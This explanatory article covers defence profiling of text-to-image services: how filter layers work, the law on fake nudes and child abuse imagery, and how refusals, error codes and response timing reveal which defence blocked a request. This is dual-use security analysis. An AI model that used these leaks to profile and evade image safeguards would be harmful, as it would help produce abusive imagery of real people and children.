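# Attacks that profile the safety defences of text-to-image systems

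## How does an image service stop prohibited pictures?

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written description. It consists of an image-generating model (the generator), the interface through which people send requests, and the defences that keep prohibited pictures from reaching users. Users of OpenAI's products make about four billion images a week, according to company figures in CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Operators forbid some kinds of picture, such as sexual images of children, fake nudes of real people and extremist propaganda, but some users try to obtain them anyway.

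Many of those users guess, and try again when a request fails. Researchers have also studied a more methodical attacker, who first works out which defence is blocking a request and then adapts to it. *Defence profiling* means inferring from a system's responses which defences are active and how strict they are. An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the defence it faces. Profiling can help an attacker because a service usually has several defences, which work from different information and fail in different ways.

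### From a prompt to a picture

A generator learns from a very large collection of images paired with text. After training it can take a prompt, the user's written request, and produce a new image that fits the words. There are two common ways of doing this. A diffusion model starts from random noise, rather like the static on an untuned television, and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. A component called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and at every step those numbers steer the result towards a picture that matches. An autoregressive model instead builds the image as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each piece from the prompt and from the pieces already in place, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. OpenAI's older DALL·E models used diffusion, while the image generation that it built into its GPT-4o model is autoregressive, according to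 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safeguards.)

The generator does not check any rules in either process. It produces forbidden and permitted pictures in the same way, by drawing what its training and the prompt make likely. So the operator has to add a check before the generator runs, change the generator, check the finished picture, or penalise the person who asked. Each component that refuses, blocks or alters a prohibited request is a *defence layer*.

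Users may also reach the generator through a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, developers can send a prompt straight to the image model or use a chat model that calls the image model as a tool and can choose whether to make a new picture or edit an existing one. The chat model can also decline to call the tool. When OpenAI tested the effect of adding such refusals in 2025, the system became safer but also blocked more requests that the rules allow. Nearly every layer described below also causes this error, which is called *over-refusal*.

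### The input filter

An *input filter* checks the request before the generator makes an image. It can be a simple list of banned words, but a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text or images into categories, works better. The classifier gives each request a score *s*, for example between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles a prohibited category. The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks the request when *s* ≥ *t*. Lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited requests but also more permitted ones, unless the classifier's scores separate the two groups perfectly.

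Suppose, for illustration, that a filter wrongly blocked one permitted request in a thousand. A service handling four billion requests a week would turn away four million of them. This is one reason operators do not set the threshold as low as possible.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can see scores of this kind through the company's free filter for text and images, described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). For each category of harm, the filter returns a score, a yes-or-no flag and, where relevant, the type of input that set off the flag. Strictness can also vary among customers of the same service. OpenAI lets developers choose between default and less restrictive moderation for its image models.

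Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude picture of her. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, runs two checks on this request before it generates anything, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). First, a large language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) assesses the request against policy, and the system refuses the request if the model classifies it as a violation. If the request passes, it goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. This model is multimodal, meaning that it handles images as well as text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about what a prompt is meant to achieve. It examines all the text and images going into the generator and blocks generation if any of them break the rules.

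OpenAI also analyses uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits. The colleague's photograph may be an ordinary portrait, and an instruction to change someone's clothes is often harmless. A filter that checked each separately could pass both, even though together they would produce a prohibited picture.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, described the first check as a set of safety classifiers. By September the check was a language model, and OpenAI referred to "special-purpose safety prompts", which suggests that the model works from written instructions. If so, staff can change a rule in an afternoon by editing the instructions. Adding a rule to a classifier normally requires new labelled examples and more training.

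An input filter checks only the prompt, which leaves most of the image unspecified, including the pose, the background and very often the clothes. The generator fills in these details, so a prompt with nothing alarming in it can produce a prohibited image, and the filter cannot detect this. It can just as easily block a legitimate request. A nurse who wants an illustration for a leaflet on breast self-examination has to use words that also appear in requests for pornography, and a filter that gives those words too much weight will reject her request.

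### Defences inside the generator

A *model-level defence* is a change to the generator, or to how the operator runs it, that makes it less able or less likely to draw prohibited content. Developers can start before training, by filtering the data. OpenAI uses safety classifiers on its training data to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. A generator trained on few explicit images should be worse at producing them, though it may still produce them by combining things it learned separately. After training, developers can use *concept erasure*, which means training the generator further so that it loses a concept, such as nudity.

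OpenAI's "thinking mode", introduced with Images 2.0, is a different sort of model-level defence. The system reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's own tests, thinking mode produced a prohibited picture in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. These figures include pictures that a later filter would have blocked.

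If the defence works on the request about the colleague, the user may get a picture of her fully dressed. This is a *sanitised image*, one delivered with the prohibited element left out or replaced. The nurse could also get one, showing a woman in a T-shirt where the leaflet needed bare skin, perhaps with no notice of the change. Over-refusal in this layer is harder to notice and count than a plain refusal because the system still delivers an image.

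Training-based defences also do not take into account the circumstances of a request. Developers set the generator's tendencies during training, which may be months before the request arrives, so those tendencies do not reflect who is asking, what the same person asked yesterday, or a rule the operator adopted last week. A language model that rewrites requests has more information, since it receives at least the conversation. Training-based defences typically let prohibited pictures through because training changed the generator incompletely. The generator can still draw the prohibited thing, but does so less often or only in response to less obvious requests.

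### The output filter

An *output filter* checks the finished image before the user sees it. In Images 2.5, the same safety reasoning model that checks the inputs also checks the result, and OpenAI withholds any picture the model classifies as a violation. OpenAI still pays for the computation used to generate a withheld picture.

An image check examines what the generator actually drew, so it can catch a prohibited picture however odd or innocent the request was. A prompt check can catch some of the pictures that the image check misses. OpenAI reports that in its test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image check flagged 598 of 685 prohibited pictures, and the prompt check flagged 60 of the remaining 87. In those 60 cases, the prompt contained evidence that was either absent from the picture or missed by the image check.

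An output filter that checks only the image can't establish whether a real person is depicted without consent. A realistic nude of an invented adult can look much like one made from an uploaded photograph of a colleague. Age is also difficult to establish, since the apparent age of a drawn figure is often a matter of judgement. The purpose of an image can be unclear too, because a medical diagram, a classical painting and a pornographic picture may show the same parts of the body. An output filter therefore blocks some legitimate art and medical images, and it passes some images that are prohibited only because of facts the image doesn't show. OpenAI reduces the problem by using a model trained to consider the intent of the prompt as well as the content of the image, but a user can misstate their intent.

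Some prohibited pictures are dangerous because of the writing in them, and a filter that recognised only nudity and gore would miss them. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess infographics and other images generated from prompts meant to elicit help with making dangerous substances. In limited cases, the expert judged the content accurate enough that it could help a novice. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images. It kept this precaution for Images 2.5, where the safety reasoning model applies the policy to all inputs and outputs.

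OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 with animated GIFs among its features, CIOL reports. Any frame of an animation could break the rules, so an output filter has more to cover. The service can also keep a user's reference images for later requests, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), so an input may now come from an earlier upload. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card covering the safeguards for Images 2.6. The safeguards described here are those OpenAI published for version 2.5 in September, and some details may have changed.

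### The account

Account enforcement deals with the person rather than the picture, through warnings, limits on the rate of requests, suspension or a permanent ban. If the user with the colleague's photograph makes twenty attempts in an evening, a filter may block all twenty, but only the sequence of attempts shows that the user is persistent.

For biological risks, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to review conversations after the fact, including signals from the image monitor. It suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. The Images 2.5 card describes suspension only for biological risk, but OpenAI has announced separate measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the company announced warning screens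 for users who try to generate such material. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

Two detection methods support this work. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers explains that a perceptual hash can still match after someone has resized or compressed the file. It cannot match an image that nobody has catalogued, and newly generated images are usually uncatalogued. For those a company needs a classifier, which raises false alarms. OpenAI announced a new classifier in November, together with the warning screens. It scores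 images so that human reviewers know which to examine first. In a test on real traffic, the reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. That rate is good for sorting a review queue but would be poor for closing accounts automatically, since more than a quarter of the alerts went unconfirmed. As the press reports describe it, the classifier is part of the review process and does not change the account above of how Images 2.5 blocks a picture.

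Runway, which makes AI tools for video and images, takes a similar approach to child safety. According to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, it scans everything users provide against databases of known child sexual abuse material, runs a classifier to detect unknown material, and uses other classifiers to identify attempts to create sexual content involving children. Staff review everything flagged. In 2025, Runway sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives them. OpenAI also combines hash matching with a classifier for uploads and reports what its child safety team finds.

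Account enforcement is slower than a filter, and it cannot take back a picture that the user has already saved. It also depends on knowing who the user is. When a person uses another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI deals with the developer's account, which thousands of people may share. OpenAI's guidance therefore asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user with image requests, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to an individual and is less likely to interrupt everyone else's access because of one person's conduct. Someone who returns under a new identity may still look like a new customer. Wrongly punishing a legitimate user also does more harm in this layer than in any other, because the nurse may lose the service if her account is closed, whereas a blocked prompt delays her by only a minute.

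### Hosted services and downloadable models

All of this assumes that the operator runs the generator on its own computers. In such a *hosted* service, the user sends a request over the internet and receives only what the operator decides to return. Every request passes through the operator's filters, which the operator can tighten quickly. Developers who build on the service may be able to loosen the filtering somewhat, as with OpenAI's less restrictive moderation setting, but they do not control the underlying system.

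The developer of a *downloadable* model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, is the standard example. Its output filter is a separate model shared by the research group CompVis. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the filter is intended to identify images that are "not safe for work", which mostly means sexual ones. Because the filter is a separate program that examines pictures after the generator has made them, the generator can run without it, and the owner of the computer can leave it out. The owner can also leave out an input filter. Account enforcement does not apply, since a person running a model at home needs no account.

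That leaves the defences inside the weights, such as filtered training data and concept erasure. Researchers who work on open models have given these so much attention because they are included in the download. However, anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may be able to restore what the developer removed. The developer also cannot withdraw a published model the way the operator of a hosted service can replace a faulty version.

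### Black-box and white-box access

The same distinction largely determines what an attacker or a tester can see. Someone with *black-box access* sees only the system's responses, which may be a picture, a refusal, an error message, or a picture that doesn't quite match the prompt. *White-box access* also exposes the model's internals, including its weights and the calculations that turn a prompt into an image. This allows much more precise work, because a tester can measure how a small change in the input alters the result, while someone with black-box access has to send another request and look at what comes back.

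Members of the public have black-box access to a hosted service and white-box access to a downloadable model. The operator's staff also have white-box access to the hosted service, and can give some of it to outsiders for *red-teaming*, which means authorised attempts to make a system break its rules. Researchers often combine the two kinds of access. An experimenter may download a generator, attach a filter, and treat the combination as a black box to imitate a commercial service. The results apply to the real service only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

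Someone with only black-box access can still learn from OpenAI's system cards that Images 2.5 checks the request, the uploaded images and the finished picture, and roughly what kind of model does the checking. The cards do not include the text of the instructions given to the policy check, or the confidence level at which the safety reasoning model blocks an image. An outsider has to use the service's responses to infer how strict it is on a given subject.

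## What harm is at stake, and what does the law require?

Research papers on image generators often classify pictures only as safe or unsafe. The unsafe group may include an explicit picture of an invented adult, a fake nude of a real colleague, a sexual image of a child and a picture of a mutilated body. These harm different people, and the law treats them very differently. An attack that gets unsafe pictures past a filter in most attempts could therefore be a nuisance or a grave danger, depending on which pictures the researchers asked for.

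### Who is harmed

Many providers ban explicit pictures of adults even where the law allows them. A picture of an adult who does not exist exposes no real person, but it can distress people who come across it unwillingly, and providers do not want children to see it. These are reasons enough to keep such pictures off a general-purpose service. When a filter misses one, the user has broken the provider's rules but usually not the law.

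Countries draw that line in different places. In Britain, possessing extreme pornography is an offence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of possessing realistic pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, although that part was not yet in force in the official text as of 25 August 2026. The new offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think the people in the image were real, so a convincing generated image could count.

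The fake nude of a colleague, by contrast, has a victim. Someone can use it to humiliate or blackmail her, and viewers may mistake it for a photograph. The wrong is using her likeness without her consent.

Child sexual abuse material harms more than the child who appears in the picture. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders often make images of real children, including children they know and victims of earlier abuse, and use such images to groom and blackmail children. The images also make abuse seem normal, and their volume could make it harder for investigators to identify children who are being abused now. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove this material from the internet, found one web page with links to models tuned to the likenesses of 128 named victims.

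British law makes no exception for images of invented children. Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The term covers any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. A separate offence covers drawings and other obviously artificial images. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, sees some uncertainty about which offence applies to an image that is highly realistic but still recognisably synthetic.

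Graphic violence is harder to define. A picture of a mutilated body could be a storyboard for a horror film, a fake atrocity meant to inflame a conflict, or an attempt to torment a dead person's family. Making such a picture is generally legal. It mostly harms people who see it or believe it, so rules on similar material often limit who receives it. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes British rules that would make platforms keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds.

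### How much abuse material is there?

The IWF publishes the most widely quoted figures. They cover only material that its analysts find and confirm, so they depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and are not estimates of how much material exists.

IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the IWF was finding images at nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

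Those figures cover only still images. The IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos account for all of that growth. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, of which they placed 2,230 in Category A, the most severe class in British law.

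A 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. (The 2025 figures for images and videos add up to slightly less than 8,029, so the categories may not match exactly.) One possible explanation is that a few large collections can greatly change a yearly total. The IWF cautions in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that its figures do not necessarily represent unique individuals, and that creators sometimes generate large sets of images of the same child.

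The number of reports grew at a different rate from the number of images. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery in 2025, up 154% from 193 in 2024, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images. The 491 reports were fewer than two in every thousand of the roughly 312,000 reports of abuse material that the IWF confirmed in 2025.

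The true share is probably higher. Analysts label an image as AI-generated for reasons such as obvious mistakes in it or a statement from the victim, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As generators improve, they make fewer visible mistakes, so analysts may record a synthetic image as a photograph.

In the first half of 2026, children used the British service Report Remove to submit 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked. They submitted 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these figures include images made with ordinary editing tools as well as AI.

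None of these counts shows whether images came from hosted services or downloadable models, or whether anyone had to get round a defence, so they are of limited use on the question of profiling. The British factsheet describes offenders who further train off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. Someone running such a model at home has no provider's filter to profile.

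### The Grok episode

Grok is an AI chatbot built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In January 2026, X announced limits on Grok's image editing after an outcry over reports that users could instruct it to sexualise images of women and children. The Independent reports that X promised to stop Grok editing images of people in revealing clothes, and to block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where doing so is illegal. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety law, welcomed the limits but continued its investigation into what had gone wrong. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she still expected Ofcom to establish the facts fully.

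Users reportedly obtained these pictures by asking for them. The reports do not mention anyone working out which filter was active or adapting to it. X added its restrictions afterwards, which suggests that the defences against these requests had been weak or absent. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell which, because a very lenient filter and a missing one would both let the same request through. The reports are good evidence that such images were easy to obtain, but they do not establish how many people made them or how many they made.

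The episode shows that an attacker does not need to study a service's defences when a plain instruction works, and that large numbers of ordinary users can do harm that way. Profiling becomes useful once the operator blocks such instructions.

X's promise to block pictures of real people also applied only where the law forbids them. The protection therefore depends on where the user is, although the person in the picture may live elsewhere.

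### What providers and users must do

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that the Act bans outright. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 adds AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or generate child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. The bans cover placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. They apply from 2 December 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* confirms.

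The ban on intimate images covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, editing an existing picture does not count as manipulation if the edit neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. The ban would therefore cover removing a person's clothes in a holiday photo but not brightening a nude photograph.

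Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers more than apps built to undress people. In the version that negotiators provisionally agreed in May, it also covered placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Cuatrecasas, a law firm, notes that the final text sets out the conditions in more detail than the negotiators' opening positions did. The wording of the published regulation, rather than these summaries, governs any actual case.

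When the law requires a provider to take reasonable measures, the quality of its defences becomes a legal question. A filter may stop every prompt on a list written a year ago and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Whether a regulator would consider that filter reasonable is unsettled. A provider that knew of a published attack and did nothing would probably find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable.

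Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. This can be a program, electronic information or an online service, so the offence can cover both downloadable and hosted models. It applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent.

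A separate offence on child sexual abuse image generators carries up to five years in prison, but it was not yet in force in the text dated 25 August 2026. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a thing made or adapted for creating such images. According to the government's factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. Making, possessing or sharing the images themselves is already illegal.

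Users are liable as well. According to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*, it has been an offence since February 2026 to intentionally create a fake sexual image of an adult without their consent, even by altering an ordinary photograph. The person who asked for the nude picture of a colleague could therefore commit a crime as soon as the service delivered it, even if they never showed it to anyone.

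Different duties apply once someone has posted an image. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. It also gave platforms that host users' content until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements. The Act does not require image generators to refuse requests for such images.

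Britain has had its own 48-hour limit since 29 June 2026. It applies to search engines as well as services where users share content. Unlike the American duty, it extends to copies that the provider identifies as substantially the same, which may include cropped versions. A provider may decline to act if it considers that the content is not an intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for them.

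Ofcom's rules of 16 November 2026 go further for child abuse material. Large platforms would have to look for it in publicly shared content, including previously uncatalogued images, and all platforms that host shared content would have to permanently ban adults who share it, with some exceptions. Martin reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Companies that don't comply could be fined up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

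These British rules were written for places where people share content, but an image generator might show a picture only to the person who requested it. Parliament has given ministers the power to extend the online safety law to internet services that can generate content with AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. Because the power concerns internet services, it would not obviously apply to someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

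### The legal limit on testing

Testers usually check a defence by attacking it and seeing whether the system produces a prohibited image. If the test is for child sexual abuse material, a successful attack produces an illegal image, and good intentions do not generally make it lawful. The problem is most acute when testers adapt their attacks, because they keep trying until the defence fails.

The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law either blocks companies from testing whether an AI can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. Developers therefore cannot find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

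The government's answer was a defence for authorised testers. An earlier draft of the law dealt only with investigating child sexual abuse image generators. In November 2025, Lord Hanson announced a broader version that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). A minister told the House of Lords that the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted it too (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

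The provision allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised people a defence to a list of offences, including making or possessing indecent images of children and creating intimate images of adults. An authorised tester could investigate whether someone had built a system to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary system could be used to create it. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, impose fees, and make breaches punishable by a fine. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the government also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers with any emotional effects of the work.

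The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but before it protects anyone, ministers must make regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorise particular testers. They do not appear to have made any regulations yet. In the EU, the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, according to Orrick, so testers' legal position may differ between member states.

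Without authorisation, a tester has to use indirect methods, and even these need legal advice in the country concerned. An operator can disconnect the generator, so that no picture can result, and check whether the input filter blocks written requests, but this tests only one layer. A tester can also use explicit pictures of invented adults as a substitute, or work with adults who have agreed to the use of their likeness, where the law and the provider's terms allow it. But a filter that performs well on adults may do worse on children, particularly when a figure's age is ambiguous.

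Developers can check separately whether a generator can draw adult nudity and whether it can draw children. A model that cannot draw nudity presents less risk of combining the two, although a model that can draw both will not necessarily combine them. To test an output filter, an organisation legally authorised to hold known abuse images could run the filter on them and give the developer only the scores, so that no image leaves its custody. This test would measure how well the filter recognises known material, which may differ from what a new generator produces.

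Attack studies usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of prohibited requests for which the tester obtains a prohibited image. Independent researchers cannot lawfully measure this rate for child sexual abuse material by generating the images. A high rate for adult nudity may mean other defences are weak too, but a low rate does not show that a service protects children.

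## What does a failed request reveal about the defences?

An image service may respond to a request for a prohibited picture with a written refusal, an error message, a black rectangle, or a picture with something missing. Different layers of defence tend to produce different responses, so the way a request fails is evidence about which layer acted. Operators reveal some of this evidence deliberately, because honest users need to know what went wrong, and some by accident.

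### What the user sees

A written refusal usually comes from a layer that checks the request before any image is generated. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack based on defence profiling and treat a written refusal as a sign of an active input filter. That is often right, but according to Google Cloud's documentation, either a separate filter may block the prompt or the model itself may reply that it can't generate unsafe images. A user who sees only a written refusal can't easily tell which happened.

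A black, blurred or missing image usually means that an output filter withheld a finished picture. Yang and colleagues interpret it this way, though an operator could return the same placeholder for a blocked prompt. If the output filter did act, the request must have passed the input filter, and the generator must have drawn something that the output filter classified as prohibited. A refusal at the input stage reveals nothing about the output filter, which never ran.

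A sanitised image points to a model-level defence, such as concept erasure or a system that rewrites requests. The generator ran and the service delivered the result, but something steered the image away from the request. Yang and colleagues count an image as sanitised when a classifier finds nothing prohibited in it and it matches the request poorly, though many ordinary bad images would also meet both criteria.

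A user may also see account enforcement, as a warning or a suspension. But if reviewers act days after a request, the user may not know which request prompted the action.

### Error codes and delays

Developers who connect their own software to an image service often see more detail about a failed request than people who use an app. On Google's service, a refusal written by the model has the same status as any reply that ended normally. The service returns a reason for blocking a prompt, and a status such as "IMAGE_SAFETY" for a blocked image. Depending on the developer's settings, the response may also include a numerical support code. Google lists 23 of these codes in 13 categories, including violence, hate and celebrities. Eleven codes apply only to prompts, eleven only to images, and one to both. Except for the code that covers both, each code shows the developer what kind of content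 the filter detected and whether it was in the prompt or the image.

Knowing whether the filter blocked the prompt or the finished image helps honest customers, but attackers get the same information. A nurse whose request for a leaflet illustration on breast self-examination was blocked, for example, would know where to take the problem.

Other companies have made different choices. According to OctoAI's 2024 page *Trust & Safety API responses*, the company returned an error for a blocked prompt but an empty image marked "removed_for_safety" for a blocked picture. Kaiber's *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?* explains that the company, which offers AI tools for making images and video, uses one moderation message for problems with an uploaded reference image, the prompt or the finished media. Users who can't work out the cause have to ask its support team.

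For text generation, OpenAI provides more than error codes. Developers can request separate moderation scores for the model's input and output, which reveal more than a yes-or-no block does.

The time a system takes to reject a request may reveal which filter blocked it, even if every filter produces the same error message. An input filter can reject a request before the generator starts, whereas an output filter has to wait for a picture. An operator can decide what the message contains, but has less control over how long it takes to arrive.

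A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Error in Image Generation API*, gives a small example. In May 2023, a developer asked in Portuguese for a picture of rice pudding and received a generic safety rejection with no error code, but the response header listed a processing time of 466 milliseconds. That seems short for generating an image with the technology of the time, so an early check on the prompt probably caused the rejection. The comparison would be firmer if the post included the time for a successful request.

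Researchers do not appear to have published timing measurements for image filters, but they have found timing leaks in other systems. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) examines databases that find all the records matching a query and then remove those the user is not allowed to see. The response takes longer when more forbidden records match, even though the user receives none of them. An image output filter also withholds a result after the system has generated it.

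Language models also leak information through timing, an unintended route that security researchers call a *side channel*. A service can answer faster when it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request, so the delay reveals whether someone has recently sent similar text. *Mirage* (2026) estimates that a single probe of this kind reveals "at most a few bits". *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that identified users' queries with more than 90% accuracy, but it also used the sizes of data packets and the boundaries between processing steps. On an image service the signal would be noisy, because the delay also depends on how busy the service is and how far away the user is.

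### Measuring the leak in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities. Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues point out in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* that 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any word in a dictionary of 712,786 words.

Suppose a service has three layers, and a failed request is equally likely to have stopped at any of them. Before seeing the response, the user has log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about which layer stopped the request, which is more than one yes-or-no answer can resolve. If each layer produces a different response, seeing the response removes all of that uncertainty.

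Now suppose that two layers share a response. The user sees the shared response two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. When each layer always responds in the same way, the average information in a response is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of response *i*. Here that gives (1/3) × log₂(3) + (2/3) × log₂(3/2), or about 0.92 bits. In a third of cases the user learns exactly which layer acted. In the rest, an even choice between two layers remains. If all three layers share one response, the user learns nothing about which layer acted.

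| Responses from three equally likely layers | Average information revealed | Chance of then guessing the layer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 1.58 bits | 100% |
| Two the same | 0.92 bits | 67% |
| All the same | 0 bits | 33% |

The layers are unlikely to be equally active. If the input filter caused 90% of failures and the other two layers 5% each, a distinct response for each layer would reveal only 0.57 bits per failure on average, because the user could usually have guessed which layer was responsible. The rare responses would still be very informative. Google's 23 codes could reveal at most log₂(23), or about 4.5 bits, per response, and only if all the codes were equally common. That information would include the category of content as well as the stage at which the filter found it.

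The number of bits a failed request reveals doesn't measure how much the information helps an attacker. One who knows for certain that the output filter acted still has no request that gets past it.

### The precedent from cryptography

Small information leaks have done serious damage before. Many encryption systems work on fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills any unused space at the end of a message with *padding* in a set pattern, which the receiver checks after decryption. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that if the receiver reports bad padding, an attacker can recover the text of an intercepted message without the key. The attacker sends altered copies of the message and notes which ones cause a padding error.

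This took about 1,024 attempts on average for an eight-byte block. Such a block holds at most 64 bits of information, so each attempt yielded no more than a sixteenth of a bit on average. The attack worked because the attacker could make so many attempts. Vaudenay also warned that if a receiver discarded badly padded messages without replying, an attacker might still be able to learn the same thing from the lack of activity.

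Developers of SSL/TLS, the software that protects web and email connections, responded by using the same error message for bad padding and for a failed integrity check. Canvel and colleagues showed in 2003 that attackers could still tell the two errors apart by timing the response, because the server checked the padding first and did the slower integrity check only if the padding was correct. In their test on a local network, response times averaged about 21.6 milliseconds when the padding was wrong and 23.6 when it was right. Individual times varied by almost as much as the gap between the averages, so the attacker had to repeat the measurement. Even so, they estimated that someone close to the server could obtain an email password in less than an hour.

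The TLS standards required developers to make correctly and incorrectly formatted messages indistinguishable, as a defence against a related attack. But more than a decade after Vaudenay's paper, Schinzel, Tews and colleagues found four new side channels in products that were supposed to do this, three of which depended on timing.

Research on language models gives direct evidence that refusals can reveal a system's defences. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) could tell from a system's refusals whether it used any of four open-source guardrails (separate models that screen text), with perfect accuracy when the guardrail checked the input.

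The comparison with cryptography has limits. A padding check always gives the same answer to the same message, and the attacker learns something from it about the text they want. An attacker who learns about an image service's defence from a refusal still has to use that knowledge to produce a prohibited picture, and the service may respond differently to the same request later.

### Why the inference can fail

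Defence layers overlap, so a refusal reveals at most which layer blocked the request, and other layers might have blocked it too. For example, OpenAI checks each prompt twice in Images 2.5. When both checks would have blocked a request, the user sees only the result of the first.

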